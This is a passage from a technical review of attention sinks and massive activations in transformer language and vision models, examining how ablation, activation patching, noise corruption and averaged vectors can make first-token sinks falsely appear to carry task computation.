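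A head that attends mostly to a sink can still be important. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, audio and text. Removing a head with an average sink weight of 0.88 lowered the overall score on a hallucination benchmark by 2.68%, while removing one with a weight of 0.76 raised it by 1.36%. One possible explanation is that a head that is dormant on most tokens is still important on a few. Yoo and colleagues favour another, in which the sink's value vector is small but still matters, acting as a shared bias that the head adds to nearly every token. Both explanations are compatible with a sink that carries no information about the text.

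Yoo and colleagues also set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos, fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. They conclude that the key carries meaningful information. But the change also redistributed attention over all the other tokens, which could have caused the drop even if the key held no information about the video.

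### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks, which leave many heads doing almost nothing, benefit a model by slowing what they call *over-mixing*. Attention repeatedly adds averages of other tokens' values to each hidden state. Over many layers, or in a long text, this can make the hidden states so similar that differences between tokens are lost.

They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers. If $x$ stands for the hidden states, their bound is

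$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\,\bar a^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Each path runs from $i$ to $j$ with one step per layer. The factor $\bar a$ for a step sums the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for a state that stays at its position, and $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. A sink lowers the weights between ordinary tokens, and these reductions multiply along a path. If sinks receive 80% of the attention, a path with three steps between different tokens keeps 1/125 of its weight. But the bound treats the attention weights as fixed, and a smaller bound does not prove that the actual effect is smaller.

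Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "the greatest writer" to "the best writer", which kept the number of tokens the same. They then compared the hidden states for the two versions at every layer and position. With BOS at the start, the changed word had a limited effect. Without BOS, it affected other tokens much more, and attention in the heads they examined became more even.

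The result fits the explanation but does not isolate mixing as the cause. Leaving out BOS removes a sink, but it can also create a condition that was absent from the model's training. In a 120-million-parameter model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always in first position, leaving it out cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may therefore come from general disruption to the model. The published comparison also covers only a single word in a single passage.

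If the mixing explanation is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should also have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that gave BOS an average weight above 0.8, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.3. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. The largest model has 16,128 heads, so about 12,600 of them give most of their attention to a token that carries no information about the text. In separate training runs with small models, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became common with longer texts, although the models reached similar losses.

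These trends do not favour the mixing explanation over the do-nothing one. A larger model may have more specialised heads, so more of its heads would be irrelevant to any particular text. The two explanations are also compatible, because a head that does nothing also adds no mixing, so the same behaviour can be useful to both the head and the model as a whole.

### Sinks that broadcast

A sink with a value vector of ordinary length sends nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. Fesser and colleagues call this *broadcast*. They studied it mainly in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens and have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. They built one small task for a broadcasting sink and another for a do-nothing sink, then tested what the sinks contributed, because the two look alike on an attention map.

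The do-nothing task used one attention head without a feed-forward network. Each input contained 32 tokens, each a list of 64 random numbers. The correct output for some tokens was the token unchanged, so the head had to add nothing, while for the rest it was zero, so the head had to add a vector that cancelled the token. Token 0 did not depend on the input and did not count towards the error, which left it free to serve as a sink. After training, the tokens that needed no change placed 99.3% of their attention on token 0, compared with 1.2% for the others. Token 0's value vector, as added to the hidden state, had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

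The broadcast task used two layers, each with one head and a feed-forward network. In every input, the model had to find the token that pointed furthest in a fixed direction $u$ and add a rotated copy of it to all 32 tokens:

$$y_i = x_i + x_{j^*}R, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j\,\langle x_j, u\rangle$$

Here $R$ is a fixed rotation. The source token $j^*$, which varied between inputs, became the sink. On average it received 93% of the attention in the first layer and 97% in the second.

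Fesser and colleagues then intervened on the value path and the score path separately. On the value path, they kept all attention weights unchanged and replaced the sink's value with a vector of zeros, the sink's value from another input (the donor), or the value of an ordinary token from the donor. On the score path, they set the attention to the sink to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. The table gives the mean squared error for each task. Its last column gives the error against the output that would be correct if the donor's source token had been broadcast to the recipient's tokens.

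| Intervention on the sink | Do-nothing task | Broadcast task, layer 2 | Broadcast task, against the donor's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Set its value to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| Insert the donor's sink value | 0.019 | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| Insert an ordinary value from the donor | 0.500 | 2.013 | 2.123 |
| Remove attention to it | 0.144 | 2.269 | 2.332 |

Setting the sink's value to zero distinguishes the two kinds of sink. It made no difference in the do-nothing task, where the value was already close to zero, but it ruined the broadcast. Removing attention to the sink raised the error in both tasks, so it does not distinguish them. The error rose in the do-nothing task because the tokens that had relied on the sink took in ordinary values instead. Inserting an ordinary value at the sink did even more damage in that task, which confirms that only the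 sink's tiny value had kept the heavy attention from producing a large update.

Showing that a sink holds information about a particular input also requires the donor patch. In the second layer, inserting the donor's sink value reduced the error against the donor's content from 1.914 to 0.230. The outputs of all tokens changed in nearly the same way, and the average change had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the difference between the donor's and the recipient's content. Inserting an ordinary value from the donor changed the outputs by about as much but brought them no closer to the donor's content. The sink's value therefore carried the specific vector that the model was broadcasting.

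A large effect from zeroing a token's value does not show that the value carries the content the model finally broadcasts. In the first layer, setting the source token's value to zero raised the error to 4.37, even more than in the second layer. But inserting the donor's value raised the error only to 0.10 and barely reduced the error against the donor's content, from 1.914 to 1.868. The model therefore depended on something in the first-layer value other than the content it finally broadcast.

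Trained vision transformers contain both kinds of sink. In DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks, mainly in the early and middle layers, whose value vectors were less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. A second group, mainly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added a vector to every token that had nearly the same direction each time but varied in size. Setting the sinks' value vectors to zero had little effect for the first group and a large effect for the second.

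In the donor test, Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcasting sink's value with the corresponding value from another image. This changed the final hidden states much less than inserting an ordinary value did, so most of what these sinks broadcast was the same for every image. Such a sink contributes to the computation but carries little information about the input, much like the shared bias that Yoo and colleagues propose. So far, strong evidence that a sink broadcasts specific content comes from the toy model, whose task required it.

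Giving heads another way to do nothing does not necessarily remove sinks either. Fesser and colleagues trained image models with and without a learned gate that can directly shrink the output of attention. The gate reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to none, as the do-nothing explanation predicts, but raised broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The fall in do-nothing sinks appears only under a fairly loose definition of a sink, because under a stricter one the model without the gate has almost none to begin with. The increase in broadcasting sinks appears under both definitions.

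### When a sink can hold information about the text

Without a causal mask, a token that stands for no part of the input can still come to represent the whole input. Vision transformers often have a *class token* for this purpose. In Fesser and colleagues' ungated model, the class token accounted for most of the sinks, and a linear classifier that read only its final state chose the correct category out of 1,000 for 60% of images. The first token of a bidirectional language model such as BERT can also attend to the whole sentence, so patching it may transfer information about the text, unlike patching BOS in Llama.

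In a causal model, a sink later in the text can attend to everything before it, so a full stop after 20 words could hold a summary of the sentence. But some later sinks arise because they attend mainly to themselves in early heads, so they receive little information from neighbouring tokens.

A later sink can also be useful without holding a summary. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that these sinks "catch, tag and release" the tokens that attend to them. They prove that a model with two attention layers can use this mechanism to average only the numbers that come after a separator. In the first layer, all the numbers after the separator attend to it and copy a large value, the tag, into one coordinate. The causal mask prevents earlier numbers from doing the same. In the second layer, the last token attends only to the tagged numbers and averages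 them. The tags therefore record which numbers come after the separator, even though the separator's content is the same in every sequence.

The evidence from a trained language model is weaker. In Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found that tokens formed groups according to which of two sinks they attended to, and that a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. This suggests that the tags last, but it does not show that later layers use them. The proposal also applies only to sinks whose position depends on the text. For the first token, Zhang and colleagues accept the earlier explanations that a sink switches heads off or provides a bias.

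Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tested what happens when the first token is allowed to attend to the text. They changed the causal mask in a single layer, and only while the model processed the prompt. In that layer the first token could attend to the whole prompt, while every other token kept its usual mask. The first token's attention output then changed from its own value to a weighted average over the prompt:

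$$\text{output}_0 = v_0 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{output}_0 = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_{0j}\,v_j$$

In two Qwen models that process images and text, the first token's hidden state was nearly the same for every input. After Zhu and colleagues changed the causal mask, it varied at least as much as an ordinary token's. To test whether the state could be matched to its prompt, they compared it, for each of 500 inputs, with the average state of the other tokens in every input and picked the closest. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. The match was correct for up to 68% of inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, depending on the layer. The causal mask, rather than the token's lack of meaning or its role as a sink, had prevented it from holding information about the prompt.

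The models could also make some use of the change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2 with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 60.9. Part of the gain could come from freed attention, because later tokens attended less to the first token once its state had changed. In Llama, attention to the first token fell by only 2 percentage points, so freed attention is unlikely to explain the whole gain. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell by 52 points, yet the average score on four image benchmarks rose only from 77.3 to 78.6. Zhu and colleagues did not separate the effect of freed attention from the models' use of the changed state.

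Yoo and colleagues had less success with a similar change. They relaxed the mask for sink tokens from the layer where the sinks first appeared to the second-to-last layer. The heads' outputs at the sinks remained nearly identical, and benchmark scores rose by at most 0.25 percentage points. The two experiments used different models and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But giving a sink access to the text evidently does not guarantee that it will encode much information about it.

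## How can patching or ablating a sink look like evidence of computation?

Disturbing an attention sink can greatly change a head's output even when the sink holds nothing about the text. The reason lies in the softmax. Let $s_j$ be a head's score for position $j$, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all positions except the sink at position zero. The sink's weight is then

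$$a_0 = \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_j}$$

Suppose an intervention changes the sink's score from $s_0$ to $s_0'$ and leaves all other scores alone. The other tokens' weights keep their numerators but get a new denominator, so the intervention multiplies each of them by

$$M = \frac{e^{s_0} + Z}{e^{s_0'} + Z}$$

Removing the sink from attention sets $e^{s_0'}$ to zero, so $M$ becomes $1/(1 - a_0)$. Setting the sink's key to zero instead makes $s_0'$ zero, so $M$ becomes $(e^{s_0} + Z)/(1 + Z)$.

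### A worked example

Take a head that can attend to nine content tokens, each with a score of 0, and to a sink with a score of $\ln 81$ (about 4.39) and a value vector of zeros. The exponentials are 1 for each content token and 81 for the sink, which add up to 90. The sink therefore takes 81/90, or 90%, of the weight, and each content token gets 1/90. If $\bar v$ is the average of the nine content values and $u$ is the value of some ordinary token, the possible interventions give these results:

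| Change to the sink | Weight on the sink | Weight on all content | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | $0.1\,\bar v$ |
| Delete it from attention | none | 1 | $\bar v$ |
| Set its key to zero | 0.1 | 0.9 | $0.9\,\bar v$ |
| Set its value to zero | 0.9 | 0.1 | $0.1\,\bar v$ |
| Give it the value $u$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | $0.9\,u + 0.1\,\bar v$ |
| Give it an ordinary token's key and value | 0.1 | 0.9 | $0.1\,u + 0.9\,\bar v$ |

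Deleting the sink multiplies the content tokens' contribution by ten, and zeroing its key multiplies it by nine, even though those tokens have not changed. Zeroing the sink's value has no effect because it was already zero. If an ordinary value replaces it, that value gets a weight of 0.9, which is 81 times the weight of any word in the text.

The last row shows the result of overwriting the sink's whole hidden state with that of an ordinary token whose key also scores 0. The head then treats the position as a tenth content token. Most of the change in the head's output comes from the attention that the sink no longer takes, and only a little from the inserted vector.

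The same operations do very little at an ordinary position. Deleting one of the nine content tokens multiplies the weights of the others by 90/89, a rise of about 1%. A researcher who deleted each position in turn would find that deleting the sink changes the output far more than deleting any other token, although the sink is the only position whose own contribution to the output is zero. Even lowering the sink's score by 0.69, which halves its exponential, multiplies the content's contribution by 90/49.5, or 1.82.

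The effect can even look specific to a task. Suppose the head's normal output adds 0.2 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and later layers pass on any change in proportion. Deleting the sink raises that contribution to 2.0. On a prompt where the head's output favours the wrong answer by 0.2, the deletion lowers the logit difference by 1.8. On a prompt where the head reads nothing relevant, the logit difference stays the same. The effect varies between prompts much as it would if the sink held information about them, but the variation comes from what the head reads from other tokens.

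The exact factors do not carry over to a trained model, because the sinks' value vectors are small but not zero. The intervention also changes many heads at once, and their changed outputs alter the queries and keys in later layers.

The example's general pattern holds in trained vision transformers. Fesser and colleagues took sinks with very short value vectors and replaced each value with zeros, the head's average sink value, or a sink value from another image. All three replacements left the final hidden states almost unchanged. Inserting an ordinary value or removing the attention to the sink disrupted them much more.

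Some methods use the score path deliberately. For example, ZeroTuning, which Zhu and colleagues describe, steers a model's behaviour by adjusting how much attention each head gives to the first token. This adjustment can change task performance without involving any information stored at that token.

### When a patch at position zero must have no effect

Patching between two prompts that start with the same tokens gives a different result from ablation. In a causal model, every hidden state before the first differing token is identical in the two runs, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing.

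The proof uses the way in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the model's computation. With positions numbered from zero, the state at position $i$ starts as the sum of a token embedding and a position vector, and each layer computes the next state only from positions up to $i$:

$$h_i^{(0)} = \text{emb}(x_i) + \text{pos}(i), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = F_l\left(h_0^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\right)$$

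Let two prompts $x$ and $x'$ agree at every position before $m$. Their states before $m$ are equal at layer 0 because the tokens and positions are equal. If the states before $m$ are equal at layer $l-1$, they are also equal at layer $l$, because for any $i < m$ the function $F_l$ receives only states at positions up to $i$, which are the same in both runs. By induction, the states before $m$ are equal at every layer. The same holds for models with rotary embeddings, which put the position into the queries and keys instead.

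The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" first differ after "The", so patching the hidden state, key or value at BOS or "The" must give a recovery score of 0 at every layer, apart from rounding error. This is true however much attention BOS receives, and it is also true of any sink inside a longer shared opening, such as a line break in instructions that both prompts repeat. The score need not be 0 for a full stop after the first difference, because that token can attend to the words that differ.

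A nonzero effect at position zero must therefore have one of these causes:

- The experiment ablated the state or added noise to it. Neither operation copies a state from a matching run, so the position receives numbers that it would not otherwise have had.
- The first tokens differ. This happens when a model runs without BOS and the word under study comes first, or when only one of the two runs has a BOS token.
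- The patch crosses positions or models. When Ran-Milo and colleagues exchanged the processed position signals of GPT-2's first two tokens, attention to position zero fell to 6.2% of its usual level, although the exchange moved no information about the text.
- The model lets the first token attend to later ones, either because it has no causal mask or because a researcher has relaxed the mask.
- The code has a bug. The program may write to the wrong position, for instance, or add BOS to one prompt only.

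Models without a causal mask need separate treatment because position zero may not be special in them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* that the first token's states in the encoder of T5-3B, which can attend in both directions, have the same distribution as those of later tokens. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in the image generator SD3, position zero receives the most attention of any position less than 0.1% of the time, and that intervening there did not lower image quality. An experiment that treats position zero as the sink in such a model would test the wrong token.

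### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

The contrast between removing a state and replacing it with a typical one is clearest in the work that gave massive activations their name. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, changed only the massive coordinates, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. In Llama 2 7B, that meant changing at most four numbers out of about 40,000 in the hidden states of a short input. They measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice or yes-no benchmarks:

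| Change | 7B, WikiText perplexity | 7B, accuracy | 13B, WikiText perplexity | 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set massive activations to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set them to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting a few numbers to zero left the models unable to do any of the tasks, with accuracy no better than the roughly 40% that guessing would give. A researcher who had tested only one task would have seen a large effect and could easily have concluded that these numbers were part of the circuit for that task.

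The third row rules that out. Sun and colleagues computed the means on 100 unrelated sequences, so the means contain no information about the test text, yet the models worked as well as before. The massive activations also hardly vary. The largest one in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean, and the largest in Llama 2 13B varied by 1.1%. Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds regardless of its input.

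They also set the same number of median-sized activations to zero and saw no drop in performance. This control is weak because it matches the number of coordinates changed but not the size of the change. A median activation in Llama 2 7B is about 0.2, so zeroing it changes the hidden state thousands of times less than zeroing a value of 2,557. Replacing the large activations with their mean is more informative because it shows that the model can tolerate losing everything specific to the input in those coordinates.

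In the 7B model, massive activations also occur at the first full stop or line break, so the collapse does not come from position zero alone. In the 13B model they occur only at the first token, so its results are better evidence about position zero. Because the experiment replaced only the massive coordinates, it also does not test whether the thousands of other coordinates at those tokens hold anything useful. The causal mask prevents a BOS token at position zero from holding information about the text that follows, but the question remains open for a full stop in the middle of the text.

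Owen and colleagues repeated the test on many more models, with BOS at the start of the input. They took separate means for first tokens and for later ones, because the values differ greatly in size between the two. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
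| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Mean replacement was harmless in all of these models, but the damage from zeroing ranged from almost nothing to complete collapse, even between two sizes of Gemma 2. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would damage, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where massive activations rise steeply in the first layers, stay flat and fall steeply at the end.

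GPT-2's resilience matters because so much interpretability research uses the model, and a zero ablation that is harmless in GPT-2 may not be harmless in Llama. GPT-2 may be resilient because it rebuilds what the intervention removes. Ran-Milo and colleagues observed that its later feed-forward networks process the position signal in much the same way as the first one, though more weakly.

### Needed by the model or holding the answer

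The results so far support the conclusion that the model needs a certain state to work, but not that the state holds the answer. If a state held the answer "Paris", replacing it with its average over unrelated texts should destroy the answer, and inserting the corresponding state from a prompt about Rome should push the output towards "Rome". Replacing a massive activation at position zero with its average does not destroy the answer, and inserting the BOS state from the Rome prompt changes nothing because the two states are identical.

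Ablation is particularly prone to this confusion. Patching traces only what differs between two prompts, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablating a state affects the output if the state matters for any feature of the prompt, including its language. A sink matters for nearly everything the model does, so ablating it affects almost any measure of performance.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) formalizes the difference between patching and ablation in a simplified single-block model. The effect of patching a component $i$ depends on $\beta_i \delta_i$, where $\beta_i$ is the component's influence on the output and $\delta_i$ is the contrast it carries between the two inputs. The effect of ablating it depends on $\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$, where $\alpha_i(x_B)$ is what it carries on one input. Neither quantity bounds the other without further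 assumptions.

The theory concentrates on redundancy. If several components each carry enough contrast to flip the output, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one may do nothing because the others remain. A BOS token is the opposite case. Its state is the same in both runs, so its contrast $\delta$ is exactly zero, but that state can be enormous on any one input. The theory covers removing weights, not masking a sink, so it applies here only by analogy. But it explains how the same position can have a huge ablation effect and a patching effect of zero.

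### Scaling one coordinate in GPT-2

The collapse that Sun and colleagues caused does not show which part of the computation broke. Dial (2025), in *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, made a much smaller change in GPT-2 small and observed the attention weights directly. At position zero only, Dial raised or lowered coordinate 447, where the massive activation reaches about 3,000, by a fixed step of 0.1.

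Dial made the change after the normalisation step that comes before attention. GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the average of all coordinates, so a change made earlier would have spread to every one of them. Made afterwards, it affects a single coordinate of the input to the key and value matrices. If $w$ is the part of the key matrix that reads coordinate 447, raising the coordinate by $\delta$ adds $\delta w$ to the key at position zero. The score that a query $q$ gives to position zero then changes by

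$$\Delta s_0 = \frac{\delta\,(q \cdot w)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

No other score changes within that layer, so attention to position zero rises whenever $q \cdot w$ is positive. When Dial raised the coordinate, this attention rose for 99.9% of head-position combinations in layers 4 to 11. Lowering the coordinate had the opposite effect.

Coordinate 447 at position zero has the same value for every prompt, and it helps set how nearly every head in the later layers divides its attention. Under softmax, a small change $\Delta s_0$ changes the weight on every other token by a fraction of about $-a_0\,\Delta s_0$. A patch or ablation that happens to lower this coordinate will therefore make almost all of these heads attend more to the text, whatever the text is about.

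The test used one short prompt and measured only attention, so it does not show how much the model's predictions would change, or that every head attends strongly to position zero. In head 0 of layer 7, most queries had a negative score with the complete key at position zero. The massive coordinate raised that score, but the key has such a small norm that a constant bias in it lowered the score by more.

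### A head that mostly attends to the first token

A sink can also affect results when researchers ablate a head that attends to it, rather than intervening on the sink itself. *Investigating Echo Tasks in Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, Part 1*, a LessWrong post, describes such a case. The experiment used prompts such as "repeat the following word: cat" and "echo the following word: cat", with 44 words in all, to look for the parts of the model that produce the word.

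When the author converted the intermediate hidden states into logits, the correct word emerged rather suddenly, usually around layer 22. The author then set the output of each head in that layer to zero. Heads 0, 2 and 7 had the largest effects on the correct word's logit for both versions of the prompt, and head 2 had the largest. In the larger set of words, head 2 stayed among the top three in whichever layer the word emerged. On this evidence alone, head 2 looks like it copies the word.

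But head 2 sent about 90% of its attention to the token at position zero, which the post calls the BOS token. (Qwen has no dedicated BOS token, but the two prompts start with different words, so some shared token must have come before them.) The hidden states at that position had a cosine similarity of 1 between prompts. The causal mask keeps this token from receiving the instruction or the word itself, so the author rejected an initial suspicion that it carried one of them to head 2.

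The post suggests that removing the head forced the softmax to redistribute its weights in a way that training had not prepared the model for. That can't have happened inside head 2. Zeroing a head's output takes place after its softmax, so the head's weights stay as they were. What disappears is the sum

$$\text{output}_i = 0.9\,v_0 + 0.1\,\bar v_i$$

where $v_0$ is constant and $\bar v_i$ is what the head took from the prompt. Losing the first term deprives later layers of a constant that they may have come to rely on, and this can change their attention in turn. Losing the second term removes information about the prompt, possibly including the word.

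The attention weights do not show which loss mattered more. If $v_0$ were a tenth as long as an ordinary value, the constant term would have a length of about 0.09 and the text term about 0.1, so the 10% of attention on the text would contribute slightly more than the 90% on the sink. The author proposes checking where that 10% goes and replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero, which would preserve the constant term.

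Another measure in the same post gave a different result from the ablation. *Direct logit attribution* calculates how much a head's output adds to a word's logit without passing through later layers. For "cat", it ranked heads 3 and 4 near the top for both prompts, and the largest contribution of any head in layer 22 was only 0.065. Head 2 therefore seems to affect the output mainly through later layers, but so would either a useful constant or a signal that later layers process further. The author recorded only the change in the correct word's logit, so the ablation may have changed other words' logits by as much. The post shows that head 2 matters for the output, but not that it copies the word.

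Some circuit studies avoid this problem by excluding the first token. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) traces signals backwards through GPT-2 from heads that put more than half their attention on a single token. At position zero, this criterion would select heads that are mostly doing nothing, so the study ignores attention to the first token. This is reasonable for finding what heads copy from the text, but it also hides any effect that works by changing how much attention the sink receives.

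### Noise when the subject opens the prompt

The best-known patching experiment on factual knowledge may also have disturbed the sink in some of its prompts. Meng and colleagues studied where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the starting vector of every subject token, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings. They then restored one hidden state at a time to its clean value and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

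Across 1,000 prompts, the noise lowered that probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Among single states before the end of the prompt, restoring the one at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised the probability most, by 8.7 percentage points on average. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name.

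The example prompt begins with its subject. When GPT-2 runs without a BOS token, as it often does, "The" is at position zero, so the noise added to the subject also reaches the attention sink. The noise removes the name of the landmark, and if it also weakens the sink, the model's heads distribute attention abnormally. Restoring the state at position zero could then raise the probability of "Seattle" just by repairing the sink.

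Nobody appears to have measured how noise of this size affects attention to position zero, so the rest of this argument is inference. In the closest test, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the sink in GPT-2 small survives removing the first token's embedding but not removing the first position vector. Meng and colleagues added their noise after the model had summed the embedding and the position vector. If the coordinates of an embedding average close to zero, noise of three standard deviations is about three times as long as a typical embedding. The noise may therefore blur the position signal that the sink depends on, but it is unknown whether enough of that signal survives to maintain the sink.

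The averages give some reason to think the damage was limited. If noise had regularly broken the sink, restoring the subject's first token should have helped in many prompts, regardless of the fact being tested. But restoring the subject's earlier tokens had a low average effect in GPT-2 XL and a negative one in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. However, these averages may mix prompts that open with the subject and prompts that don't, so a sink effect in only some of them could be hard to see.

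Individual cases are harder to interpret. For a sentence about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. Meng and colleagues take this to mean that "Windows" already triggers the recall of Microsoft. That is plausible because the word alone identifies the company, but if the name opened the prompt, repairing the sink would also make the first token look decisive. They got similar results when they varied the type of noise and when they also corrupted the token after the subject, but neither check distinguishes between the two explanations.

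When the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, position zero is also the subject's last token. Restoring it brings back both the name and the sink, so their effects cannot be separated. Work on model editing shows how misleading this position can be. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which changes one fact by altering the weights of a feed-forward network. It finds a vector that represents the subject, called a key (unrelated to the keys in attention), and changes the weights so that this key retrieves the new fact. To make the edit work in different contexts, ROME averages the key over several random openings placed before the subject.

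Yang and colleagues investigated why a single ROME edit sometimes ruined a model. The standard code used the averaged key $\bar k$ in most of the formula but the key without an opening, $k^u$, in one place. With $W$ for the old weights, $v_*$ for the vector that stands for the new fact, and $C$ for a constant matrix computed from ordinary text, the code changed the weights by

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - W\bar k)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k^u}$$

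For most subjects, the key computed without an opening is similar to the averaged key, so the mistake does little harm. Nearly all the failures in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J involved a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. Without an opening, that subject's key came from position zero and differed greatly from the averaged key. In GPT-2 XL, this reduced the denominator to 0.04, compared with a typical 9.60, and made the weight change very large. In the worst case, perplexity rose from 69 to 26,085.

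Using the averaged key throughout kept perplexity at 71 or below, but most of the edits failed. GPT-2 XL gave the new fact in only 5% of these cases, compared with more than 90% for other subjects. When Yang and colleagues put a random opening before the test prompt, the success rate rose to 100%. The edited weights had contained the new fact, but the model could not retrieve it when the subject was at position zero. Without the last test, a researcher might have concluded that the edit targeted the wrong layer.

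Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoid this failure because their tokenizers put a BOS token before the subject. When Yang and colleagues removed the BOS token, these models collapsed too. Even in the GPT models, the position vector is only part of the explanation, since giving the first token the second position's vector did not fully prevent the collapse.

Noise can also distort results at positions other than zero. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second mention of a name in GPT-2 small, a first-layer head that normally helps the model detect the repetition appeared to harm performance. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because first-layer heads read the noisy vectors directly. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can still give the correct answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. They noted in 2024 that adding noise had become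 less common.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses this procedure, with the same noise of three standard deviations, on four models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It finds the same important site at the last token of the subject. These models attend in both directions, so the first token can receive information about the rest of the prompt. Restoring its state could bring back part of the fact, which cannot happen with a BOS token at position zero in GPT-2 or Llama.

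## How do first-token states distort averages, similarity scores and learned features?

Many interventions use vectors computed in advance from a large number of hidden states. Mean ablation inserts an average, steering adds a direction that is usually the difference between two averages, and a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions. If the hidden states include those at position zero, their huge norms can distort these vectors, even if the experiment later leaves position zero unchanged.

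### Averages over positions

Take two inputs that each consist of BOS and one word, in a model whose hidden states have only three coordinates. The BOS state is (300, 0, 0), the state for "cat" is (0, 1, 0) and the state for "tax" is (0, 0, 1). The two word states have a cosine similarity of 0. Averaging over both positions gives (150, 0.5, 0) for the first input and (150, 0, 0.5) for the second, and the cosine similarity of these averages is

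$$\frac{150^2}{150^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.99999$$

Even if the two word states pointed in opposite directions, the score would still be 0.99998.

Longer texts dilute the effect slowly. In a text of 40 tokens, the same BOS state adds 7.5 to the first coordinate of the average. If the 39 other states have length 1 and unrelated directions, together they contribute a vector of length 0.16. Using this average for mean ablation in the middle of a sentence would insert a state that points in almost exactly the same direction as the BOS state. Normalisation removes the difference in length, so the inserted state could act as a second attention sink. Owen and colleagues avoided this by taking separate means for first tokens and later ones.

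Differences between averages are safer if every prompt starts with BOS and all prompts have the same length, because the BOS contributions are then identical and cancel. If the prompts that show the desired behaviour have 10 tokens and the others have 12, the contributions are 30 and 25. The difference of 5 is about twelve times as large as the part that comes from the words, so the steering vector mostly reflects the difference in prompt length. Many methods avoid the problem by reading only one position. For example, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) builds its vectors from the last token of each prompt.

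### When every pair of words looks alike

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) ran into the averaging problem in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, a study of whether one model's hidden states can be translated into another's and then used there. The study covers three causal models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and the encoder of FLAN-T5-base, which has no causal mask.

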